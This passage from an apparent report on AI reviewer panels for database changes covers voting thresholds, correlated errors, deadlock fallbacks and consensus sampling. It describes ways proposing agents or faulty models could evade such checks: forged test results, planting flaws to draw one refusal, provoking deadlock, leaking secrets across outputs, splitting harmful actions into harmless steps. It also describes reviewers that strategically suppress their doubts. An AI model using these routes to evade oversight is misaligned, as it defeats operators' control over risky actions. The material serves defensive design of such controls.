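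None of these studies measured approval votes on database changes, so operators have to test their own panel. They can do it in six steps.

1. Collect safe and bad changes whose effects are known from past incidents or from runs on a copy of the database. Include deceptive changes and some that the proposing agent expects to pass. Don't let models like those on the panel decide which changes are safe, because their shared errors would then count as correct answers. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark for this reason.
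2. Have every reviewer vote alone, with the instructions and information it would have in real use, and store each vote.
3. Count how many bad changes all the reviewers approve, and how many safe changes at least one of them blocks.
4. Compare the first count with what independent errors would produce. In the opening example, five independent reviewers would unanimously approve fewer than one of 400 bad changes, while reviewers with the shared weakness would approve about 36. Shuffling each reviewer's errors among changes of similar difficulty, as Kohli did, shows how much overlap difficulty alone explains.
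5. Read every case in which the whole panel disagrees with the recorded answer. The record may be wrong: *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question with B as its listed answer for which all four models chose D. If the panel is wrong, give the reviewers fuller information and ask again, to find out whether the cause was the models or what they were shown.
6. Repeat the test with other panels on the same changes, and confirm the winner on changes that played no part in choosing it.

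The sixth step can show whether using reviewers from different developers helps. Operators should compare a panel from several developers with a panel from one developer and with repeated runs of the best reviewer. The reviewers in each panel should have similar individual error rates, or a difference in accuracy could be mistaken for a difference in independence. If the mixed panel unanimously approves about as many bad changes as the others, using several developers adds little protection.

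The test needs many bad changes, because unanimous false approvals should be rare. If a panel unanimously approves none of n bad changes, operators can be 95% confident that the true rate of unanimous false approvals is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 bad changes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Liu found that a few hundred labelled questions were enough to estimate accuracy and correlation for his formula, so operators with fewer cases can still get a rough figure.

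Gorbett and colleagues offer another check that doesn't require known answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Operators could ask each reviewer in one session whether a change is reversible, and in another whether it is irreversible. The check misses cases where every reviewer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so a clean result doesn't show that the panel is safe.

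Once the panel is in use, operators should have people examine a random sample of its unanimous approvals as well as its split votes. Gun recommends this because people who review only split votes will never find an error that every model makes. Operators can then add the sampled changes to the test set, which they should rerun whenever a developer updates one of the models.

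## Setting the approval threshold and the fallback

Operators who have stored every vote from such a test can recount them under other rules, such as requiring four approvals out of five. A looser rule lets more bad changes through but blocks fewer safe ones. The travellers face a different trade-off because their vetoes protect their own interests.

### Being overruled or failing to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the travellers' kind of trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before she knows which decisions will come up or which side she will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they add up two costs that she can expect:

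- The first is the harm from decisions that others make against her interests. It is highest when any single member can act for the group, and it falls to zero under unanimity, because she can refuse whatever would hurt her.
- The second is the effort of reaching agreement, including the value of good deals that the group never reaches. It grows with the number of people who must agree, and it rises steeply near unanimity.

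The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total.

Agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity because no member can be replaced. Under majority rule, if one member asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, every voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)", so a member can gain by holding out, as Carmen did when she padded her forbidden list. Even a slightly looser rule helps. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a landowner can get an exception to the zoning rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners object. Winning over 80% of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them.

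Buchanan and Tullock still favour something close to unanimity where a decision could do a person severe harm, such as taking away her property rights. A group can therefore use different rules for different decisions, but the travellers would have to do so carefully. If they settled the free extra by majority vote and chose one that Ana scores at 0, the offer's value to her would fall from 0.665 to 0.585, below her reservation utility.

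Compensation can also secure everyone's agreement, as Buchanan and Tullock discuss in *The Rule of Unanimity*. At $300 a night, Ana's total was 0.59, short of the 0.60 she needs. If her three teammates together paid $7 of her nightly price, her total would rise to 0.6005 and she could accept. This wouldn't work for reviewers, because paying one of them to approve a database change doesn't make the change safer.

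Software reduces the effort of bargaining, but it doesn't create deals when members want incompatible things. That is why the dissimilar teams that demanded more from Agent K rarely reached a deal.

### Weighing false approvals against blocked changes

For vetoes that catch errors, the standard model comes from Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. An organisation screens projects, some good and some bad. Its members all want the same thing but judge imperfectly and independently, and the organisation accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. Applied to database changes and written as a loss, the model is

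Loss(k) = P(fewer than k approve | safe) + κ × P(at least k approve | bad)

κ = (share of bad changes × cost of approving one) / (share of safe changes × cost of blocking one)

Blocking everything gives a loss of 1. If 10% of proposed changes are bad, κ is 1 when approving a bad change does 9 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, and 50 when it does 450 times as much.

Suppose each of five reviewers approves 90% of safe changes and 25% of bad ones, with independent errors.

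| Approvals needed | Safe changes blocked | Bad changes approved | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.9% | 10.4% | 0.11 | 5.18 |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 1.6% | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 41.0% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.46 |

At κ = 1, unanimity results in almost four times the loss of a majority vote because it blocks two of every five safe changes. At κ = 50, a majority vote results in eleven times the loss of unanimity, and is worse than blocking every change.

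If a member approves good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, Sah and Stiglitz's condition for unanimity to be the best threshold is

κ ≥ (p₁/p₂)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)

For these reviewers, the right-hand side is 1.7 with a panel of three, 22.4 with five and about 13,500 with ten. Sah and Stiglitz show that the number of approvals required should increase with the size of the committee, but more slowly. Operators who expand a panel from three to ten and still require unanimity will usually make approval far too strict. With ten of these reviewers, a unanimity rule would block 65% of safe changes.

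The operators don't need to know exactly how harmful each kind of mistake is, because each threshold is best over a range. The next table gives those ranges as the harm from approving a bad change divided by the harm from blocking a safe one. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that 20% of bad changes are deceptive and that each reviewer approves deceptive changes 85% of the time.

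| Best rule | Independent errors | 20% of bad changes deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Up to 7 | Up to 19 |
| 4 of 5 | 7 to 201 | 19 to 38 |
| 5 of 5 | 201 to 5,400 | 38 to 60 |
| Block everything | Above 5,400 | Above 60 |

(Thresholds below three are best only when a false approval costs about as much as a blocked change, or less.)

With shared errors, unanimity is the best rule only within a narrow range. Beyond that range, the panel still approves 8.9% of bad changes, so the operators would do better not to approve any change based on the panel's vote alone. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as a trial run on a copy of the database.

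One practical advantage of unanimity is that the reviewers can vote one after another and stop at the first refusal. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. It accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee but can require far fewer reviews. Deciding on a bad change would take the five reviewers 1.3 reviews on average, instead of five if they all voted. But the operators would no longer see how the remaining reviewers would have voted, and they need those votes to measure shared errors.

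### Choosing thresholds from measured votes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the screening model to correlated errors and tested it on 28 language models. Twenty were open-weight models, and the other eight included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a sentence of evidence that supported or refuted it
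- 400 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug
- 400 answers to questions that tempt people into common misconceptions

Each model voted on every item four times, for 174,384 votes in all. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate the models' approval rates and correlations and to choose a threshold for each of many committees of three to nine voters. They then measured the losses on the other half, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4.

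| How they set the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Together, the two steps reduced the loss by 15.7%. Choosing the threshold based on loss accounted for 82% of that reduction. Modelling the correlations accounted for the rest, lowering the loss by only 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Ignoring the votes and either accepting or rejecting everything, whichever gave the lower loss at each κ, would have produced an average loss of 75.

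Operators with limited time should therefore work out their costs first. Correlations matter more for predicting how well a committee will do. Predictions that included them explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. An operator who assumed independence could easily pick a reasonable threshold and still badly misjudge how many bad changes would get past it.

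This reduced loss by only about 2% for committees made up of one model sampled several times, compared with about 20% for committees that included different models. Models from the same family were no more correlated than models from different families once Li and Hai allowed for ability and task.

These results may not extend to a database. The highest κ in the experiment was 4. At that value, a false approval is 36 times as harmful as a blocked change if 10% of changes are bad. Losing a company's live data could easily be more harmful than that, and correlations may matter more at higher ratios, as they do in the five-reviewer example. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason, errors on bad items became less correlated among the open-weight models in three of the four tasks, but the frontier models showed no clear change.

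### When one refusal is reassuring

Li and Hai also show that approval by every member can be weaker evidence than approval by all but one. This can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

Suppose 10% of bad database changes come with forged test results that always fool all five reviewers. Each reviewer independently approves 10% of the other bad changes and 90% of safe ones. Then 33% of safe changes get exactly four approvals, while changes with forged results always get five and other bad changes rarely get as many as four. If 10% of all proposed changes are bad, about 1 in 54 unanimously approved changes is bad, compared with about 1 in 7,300 of those with exactly four approvals.

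*When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about courts whose judges may be under someone's control. A controlled court is hardest to tell from an honest one when the judges are unanimous, so the best rule can be to acquit when every judge votes guilty and convict when a few dissent. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea.

Operators shouldn't copy that rule directly, because an agent that knew about it could add a small flaw to each change to attract one refusal. Requiring a trial run for costly changes that every reviewer approves would be safer. The effect may also be uncommon. Among open-weight models from different families, Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, almost no difference, though the gap was larger for some pairs. Operators can look for the effect in their own test data by comparing how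 often changes with five approvals are bad with how often changes with four are.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The screening model assumes that each member votes according to its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued that jurors who think strategically won't do so under a unanimity rule. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they are voting honestly, their votes outweigh her doubts, so she should vote to convict too. Since every juror can reason this way, the jury may convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones under unanimity than under majority rule.

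The same reasoning applies to the five reviewers with independent errors. Suppose one of them sees the kind of warning sign that makes it refuse 10% of safe changes and 75% of bad ones. Its refusal matters only if the other four approve. Four honest approvals and one warning are 22.4 times as likely for a safe change as for a bad one, so at κ = 1 the reviewer should ignore the warning and approve.

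If all five did this every time, their approvals would carry no information and the argument would no longer hold. They reach a stable balance when each approves about 43% of the changes that worry it. The panel then approves 6.0% of bad changes, about 60 times as many as with honest votes.

The figure of 22.4 is also the value of κ at which unanimity becomes the best rule for this panel. A strategic reviewer has a reason to suppress its doubts only when the rule is too strict for the costs. It would vote honestly under unanimity at κ = 50 and under a four-approval rule at κ = 1. Setting the threshold by cost therefore lowers the loss and removes the incentive to suppress doubts.

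*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that the model leaves out two features of real juries: jurors who can't agree produce a mistrial, not an acquittal, and they can talk before they vote. With a mistrial possible, a juror's vote also matters when everyone else votes to acquit, because a vote to convict would prevent the acquittal. Coughlan shows that either feature can make honest voting an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by departing from it, and that unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

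Evidence about people is less reassuring. Davenport and Winet argue in *Pivotal Voting* (2022) that voters can depart from their own conclusions when their vote could tip the group's decision, including into deadlock. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen says unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

To vote strategically in this way, an AI reviewer would have to know the voting rule, expect the other reviewers to be honest and well informed, and aim for the best group decision instead of simply answering the question it was asked. It would also have to work out when its vote would change the result. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test of a related skill. A language model receives its preferences, a voting rule and information about the election, and a program checks every possible ballot to see whether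 a dishonest one would have given the model a better result. Because the test assigns the preferences, doing well on it wouldn't show that a reviewer misreports its own judgement about safety.

A reviewer could also produce the same votes without any calculation, by approving a doubtful change because four others are checking it. Srinivasan and colleagues found this kind of reliance in teams of programmers. Operators can test for both causes at once by showing reviewers the same changes but telling some that their decision is final and others that all five must approve. If the second group approves more bad changes, the operators should remove the rule from the instructions and enforce it only in the mediator's code.

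### What happens when the panel can't agree

Deadlock can be very common. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter wins over the other eleven. The agents failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs. Most runs gave the agents personas with fixed opening votes, which probably made them less likely to change their votes than ordinary reviewers, and the models (GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) are no longer current. Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's greater rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

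A unanimity rule ensures that each member gets either an agreement it accepts or the fallback, which is whatever happens when there is no agreement. The members are therefore fully protected only if the fallback f is acceptable to them too:

U_a(f) ≥ RU_a for every member a

If Ana's fallback is a free weekend at home, she loses little when the team fails to agree. If she has already paid for non-refundable flights, having no hotel might be worth only 0.3 to her. If her agent then holds out for 0.6 and the team fails to agree, she ends up with no hotel, which is worse for her than a mediocre one. Her agent should use a lower reservation utility, or the team should book a cancellable room while it negotiates.

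Doing nothing is a good fallback for most deletions, since the data can be deleted later. It is a bad fallback if the disk will be full in an hour, or if intruders are using a security hole that the change would close. A refusal can then do as much damage as a false approval, and the operators should include that damage when they estimate the harm of blocking a safe change.

**Asking a person** keeps safe changes from being lost and makes a split vote more like Coughlan's mistrial, because a doubtful reviewer's refusal no longer rejects the change. But it can create a lot of work. Out of 1,000 proposed changes, 100 of them bad, the five independent reviewers would send about 470 to a person, and nearly four-fifths of those would be safe. Somebody who keeps finding that the panel was too cautious may start approving changes without looking. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers,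 and for a deletion it should wait.

**A smaller, reversible action** can often achieve part of the goal. Instead of deleting old customer records, the agent could hide them for 30 days and delete them only after a second vote. The smaller action also has to be safe while it is in effect. Renaming a table is easy to undo, but if the table holds live bookings, customers can't reserve a car until somebody restores the name. The reviewers should approve a list of such actions in advance, so that a proposer can't provoke a deadlock to get a fallback it prefers.

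**Relaxing the rule** undoes the protection. If a change that fails to get five approvals can still pass with four, the group has a four-of-five rule. The rate of bad approvals would rise from 0.1% to 1.6% with independent errors, or from 8.9% to 16.7% with the deceptive changes. Operators who often want to relax the rule should reconsider how they weigh bad approvals against blocked good changes, and openly set a new threshold before anyone knows which change it will affect.

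### One faulty member

Under unanimity, one reviewer that refuses everything blocks every change. The cause might be a bug, a bad update, an outage that the mediator counts as a refusal, or an attacker who wants the system to stop. Each refusal triggers the fallback, so the operators need a fallback they can tolerate for as long as it takes to find the fault.

The mediator can track how often each reviewer refuses changes and alert a person when a reviewer's refusal rate suddenly shifts. It shouldn't remove that reviewer automatically, because an agent could then get rid of a strict reviewer by submitting many changes it is sure to refuse. If a person removes a reviewer, a tested replacement should take its place, because requiring unanimity among only the remaining four would raise the share of bad changes approved from 0.1% to 0.4% if errors are independent, and from 8.9% to 10.4% with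 the deceptive changes.

A four-of-five rule works much better than unanimity when a faulty reviewer refuses every change, because the other four could still pass 66% of safe changes. It works worse when a reviewer approves everything. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the panel would then approve 5.1% of bad changes, compared with 0.4% under unanimity. Unanimity is the safer rule if the operators can wait while they repair a reviewer. If a long stoppage would itself be a disaster, they should accept the four-of-five rule and put more effort into detecting reviewers that never refuse.

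## Requiring agreement on outputs instead of preferences

A reviewer can refuse a bad database change only if it notices what is wrong. Some flaws are almost impossible to notice, such as a deliberate security hole that looks like ordinary code. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai, and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for such cases that doesn't require knowing what any model prefers. Several models write outputs instead of judging them, and a program tends to return only those that enough of the models could plausibly have written.

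Unlike a person, a language model gives every possible answer a probability and draws one at random. The method relies on this to calculate how likely a second model was to write the first model's answer. If one model often writes a certain piece of code and another almost never would, the code may be unsafe even if nobody can find the flaw.

### Drawing an output and testing it

The operators choose k models and a maximum number of rounds, R. They also choose s, the number of models they assume to be safe, without having to know which ones. For each prompt, the program then follows four steps:

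1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these from lowest, p₍₁₎(y), to highest, p₍k₎(y).
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models write a database command. Versions A and B are correct, and version U contains a hidden flaw. Model 3 is faulty, and the operators have set s to 2.

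| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.383 | 72% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.307 | 72% |
| U | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.310 | 4.8% |

If the operators used a random model each time, they would get U 31% of the time. Consensus sampling draws U just as often in the first round but accepts it only about once in 21 draws. The next table shows the results as the number of rounds increases. The last column gives the maximum that the method's guarantee allows.

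| Rounds (R) | Group abstains | Group returns U | Guaranteed limit on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 15% |

Extra rounds don't change the mix of outputs the group returns. U makes up 2.9% of the returned outputs in every row, and it appears more often with more rounds only because the group abstains less.

The choice of s matters more. With s = 3, the program accepts every draw, which is the same as picking a model at random. With s = 1, it uses only the lowest probability, so any model can block an output by giving it a probability of zero. This setting is the closest to a unanimity rule and has the same weakness. Because model 3 rarely writes A or B, the group would abstain 89% of the time in a single round.

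### Why the risk has a limit

The proof is short. In any round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. The chance of accepting it has the same average in the denominator, so the two cancel:

P(a round returns y) = (p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍s₎(y)) / s

Now take the s safest models. Their probabilities for y can't add up to less than the s lowest probabilities for y. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the chance that a round returns one of them is therefore no higher than the average risk of those s models. The program runs at most R rounds, so

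P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The other models can behave in any way, even working together. Nobody has to identify the safe models or define which outputs are unsafe. The three researchers also prove that, for any given set of models, no other rule can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

The limit is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it helps only when that risk is tiny. Kalai suggests that users can perhaps trick today's models into breaking their rules 5% of the time. With ten rounds, the limit would then be 50%, which is too high to be useful. But if a safe model would plant a hidden security hole once in a million outputs, ten rounds would raise the limit only to one in 100,000.

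### How overlap prevents abstention

The chance that a round returns anything is the sum of the averages of the s lowest probabilities:

Z = Σ (p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍s₎(y)) / s, over all outputs y

In the example, Z is 0.275 + 0.220 + 0.015 = 0.51. The group abstains only if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ.

Z depends on how much the models have in common. To calculate the overlap between two models, take the lower of the two probabilities they give each output, and add these up over all outputs. The overlap is 1 if the models give every output the same probability and 0 if they never write the same thing. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90.

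A faulty minority can't reduce Z to zero if the safe models overlap. With three models, the second-lowest probability for an output is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. Z is therefore at least half of their overlap, or 0.45 here. Whatever model 3 does, the group abstains at most 55% of the time with one round and 17% with three.

The idea of using overlap came from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which proposed splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half. If a copyrighted work appears in only one half, only one model can memorise it. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and both write the same ordinary text the rest of the time. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, removes both memorised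 works and leaves the ordinary text. This is the same as consensus sampling with s = 1 and unlimited rounds.

Vyas and colleagues also tested a related rule on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to its training data, and it learned to reproduce them. The rule rejected any image to which the generator assigned a far higher probability than a model trained on one half of the data did. It rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images produced under the rule copied either picture.

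### Two small experiments

Kalai and his two co-authors first tested consensus sampling on random strings of 64 ones and zeros. One safe source produced both digits equally often, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 digits in each string. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each secret length and number of rounds.

Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much better than short ones. A safe source produces a one-digit binary secret by chance half the time, so the secret's presence is little reason to reject a string. It produces a 16-digit secret only about once in 65,000 strings, so a string with the full secret almost certainly came from the unsafe source.

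In the second experiment, three sources generated pictures for 30 prompts. Two used an image model normally, and the third hid a message in pictures that looked ordinary. With s = 2, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden message, while choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time.

| Rounds | Prompts on which the group abstained | Abstention predicted by the formula |
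|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden messages could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both normal sources used the same model and so overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave ordinary pictures zero probability. The experiment shows that the calculation works on real image data, but not that separately built models overlap enough to be useful.

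### Long answers rarely match

Overlap shrinks quickly as outputs get longer, even when the models agree on everything important. Suppose two safe models write the same text except where they choose between two synonyms. One picks the first synonym 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. With one choice, their overlap is 80%. With ten independent choices it is 53%, and with 100 it is about 4%. If there are 100 choices and a faulty third model never writes anything the safe models would write, the group would abstain 64% of the time after 20 rounds.

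Real models may do better than this, because a model that starts with one convention tends to stick to it. But Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, found that abstention was a serious problem in practice. They trained copies of a small language model on two tasks: labelling the purpose of a user's request in a fixed format, and giving medical advice in free text. Some copies learned from harmful advice and the others from sound advice. They then combined the copies in groups of four and allowed 20 rounds.

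| Copies trained on harmful advice | s | Labels returned | Medical answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 |

With s = 1, the groups returned about nine in ten labels but almost no medical answers. With s = 3, the group answered nearly every medical question, and only one of its 78 answers was harmful. Setting s to 3 was correct for this group because three of the four copies had learned sound advice. Those three learned it from the same examples, so their outputs probably overlapped much more than those of models from three companies would.

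A harmless difference in wording can stop a group of models from answering. In another test by Narang and colleagues, two models had learned to start their answers with different words. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, although the rest of each answer might have been acceptable to both.

Narang and colleagues avoid this by comparing models at every token (a word or part of a word). One of their rules starts from the original model's probabilities and changes a probability only where all the trained copies moved it in the same direction. This rule produced an answer to every request, and only 3 or 4 of its 80 medical answers were harmful, even when three of the four copies had learned harmful advice. A simpler rule, which takes the lowest probability for each token and rescales the results, gave 8 to 13 harmful answers.

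Working token by token weakens the guarantee, however. If two models overlap by 90% at every token, rescaling under the simpler rule can multiply the risk by up to 1/0.9 at each one. Over 100 tokens, the limit rises to about 38,000 times the risk of the safer model. The actual risk may be far lower, but the proof no longer provides a useful limit.

Operators could also make the models' outputs more alike. Kalai and his co-authors suggest having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the output. For the database, operators could require a single command in a standard format, with no comments and no choice of names.

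### What the guarantee leaves out

The most important assumption is that at least s models are safe. If model 2 in the opening example were as faulty as model 3, a single round would return U 45.5% of the time, and U would make up 82% of the outputs returned. The group would abstain 44.5% of the time, slightly less than before, so the operators would get no warning from the abstention rate.

Consensus sampling also fails to catch errors that all the models share. If all three had learned the same insecure way of writing a command, the method would return it.

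Consensus sampling also doesn't benefit from independent errors the way a vote does. If five models vote independently and each approves a particular bad change 25% of the time, they will all approve it only 0.1% of the time. If the operators treated "approve" and "refuse" as outputs and used consensus sampling, the five models would have identical probabilities, so the program would accept the first draw and approve the change 25% of the time. Consensus sampling is therefore better for writing a command than for deciding whether to run it.

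The program also needs the probability each model assigns to another model's complete output. Operators can calculate this for models they run themselves, but many commercial services don't provide the necessary probabilities. When Narang and colleagues tested their token-by-token rules through such services, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct returned probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens, and Kimi K2.6 returned at most twenty.

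Another difficulty is that models that reason before answering can reach the same command through many chains of reasoning, and the command's true probability is the sum over all of them. Vyas and colleagues had a similar problem with their image generator, which can reach the same picture by many routes. They applied their rule to the whole route instead of the final picture, which made their theoretical limit much looser.

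Finally, the guarantee covers one output at a time. If each output independently has a one in 100,000 chance of containing a hidden security hole, the chance of at least one hole in 100,000 outputs is 63%. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a related criticism of the copyright guarantee, which limits the risk from a single prompt but not from many.

Leaked information can add up in the same way. With R = 3, the faulty models have no more influence than if they could pick one of three drafts from the safe models or make the group abstain. Those four options carry two bits of information per output, so a 64-bit password could in principle leak over 32 outputs. A faulty model in an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a database would have many such opportunities, and could also divide one harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

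### Always returning an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The first R rounds are the same, but the program keeps every rejected output. If all the rounds fail, it shortlists up to s rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the models' probabilities, excluding the s lowest, then returns the output with the highest total.

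This adds a second term to the limit on risk:

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

ρ is the chance that the final choice among rejected outputs is unsafe. The paper treats the new term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows. That is reasonable if the models overlap a lot, but with little overlap the program will often have to return an output it has rejected.

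In the three-model example with R = 1, the variant returns the first draw whether or not it passes the test. U then appears 31% of the time, as if the operators had picked a model at random. With R = 3, U appears about 10% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original method. Part of the problem is that the program's final choice favors U over A when both are on the shortlist, because model 3 gives U 0.90 and no model gives A more than 0.60.

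The paper's own experiments look more favourable. They simulated the unsafe members and used probabilities based on real models for the safe ones. The "safe rate" is the share of requests that ended with an answer from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The next table shows abstentions and answers from unsafe models separately.

| Situation | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
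|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models working together | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models working together | Variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

In both situations, the variant gave about twice as many answers from unsafe models. It also gave far more answers from safe ones, so a randomly chosen answer was more likely to come from a safe model. The variant may be worth the extra risk for general questions, but not for commands that delete data, where doing nothing is usually a good fallback.

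The paper also proposes a compromise in which the program flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain. In the example with R = 3, the program would return U about 6% of the time and abstain about 6% of the time.

For services that don't reveal probabilities, it suggests asking each model to score the outputs instead. The proof doesn't cover such scores because, unlike probabilities, they don't cancel against the chance of drawing an output. Asking for scores also brings back the problem of finding out what a model prefers.

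### Choosing between the two methods

The 2014 protocol and consensus sampling both let a group act without a shared utility function, but they need different information and protect against different things.

| | 2014 protocol | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Each member must supply | Its forbidden set, proposals, demands and votes | Outputs, and probabilities for the others' outputs |
| Someone must know | Each member's own utilities; which issues are predictable | How many models are safe |
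| Guarantee | Every member finds any agreement acceptable | Risk is at most R times the average of the s safest models |
| Effect of one faulty member | Can block every deal | Can't block everything if a safe majority overlaps |
| Best suited to | People who want different things | Short outputs with rare, hidden dangers |

Consensus sampling would be a poor way to book the travellers' hotel because it has nothing like a reservation utility. Suppose the agents of Ana's three friends each propose a certain apartment with probability 0.50, and Ana's agent proposes it with probability 0.01 because she would rather stay at home. With s = 3, a round returns that apartment 34% of the time, so Ana could end up with a booking she doesn't want even if all four agents work perfectly. A low probability also doesn't always mean that Ana dislikes an offer. She may be happy to accept it but like others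 better, so her agent rarely proposes it.

For the database, the operators can use consensus sampling to write a command and a separate vote to decide whether to run it. If one of the three models inserts a hidden flaw in its command, the other two make that command unlikely to be chosen, even if no reviewer could have spotted the flaw. But if a user asks the agent to delete the wrong table, all three models may write the same correct command to delete it. The reviewers can still refuse to run it, provided they check the request against the data as well as reading the command.
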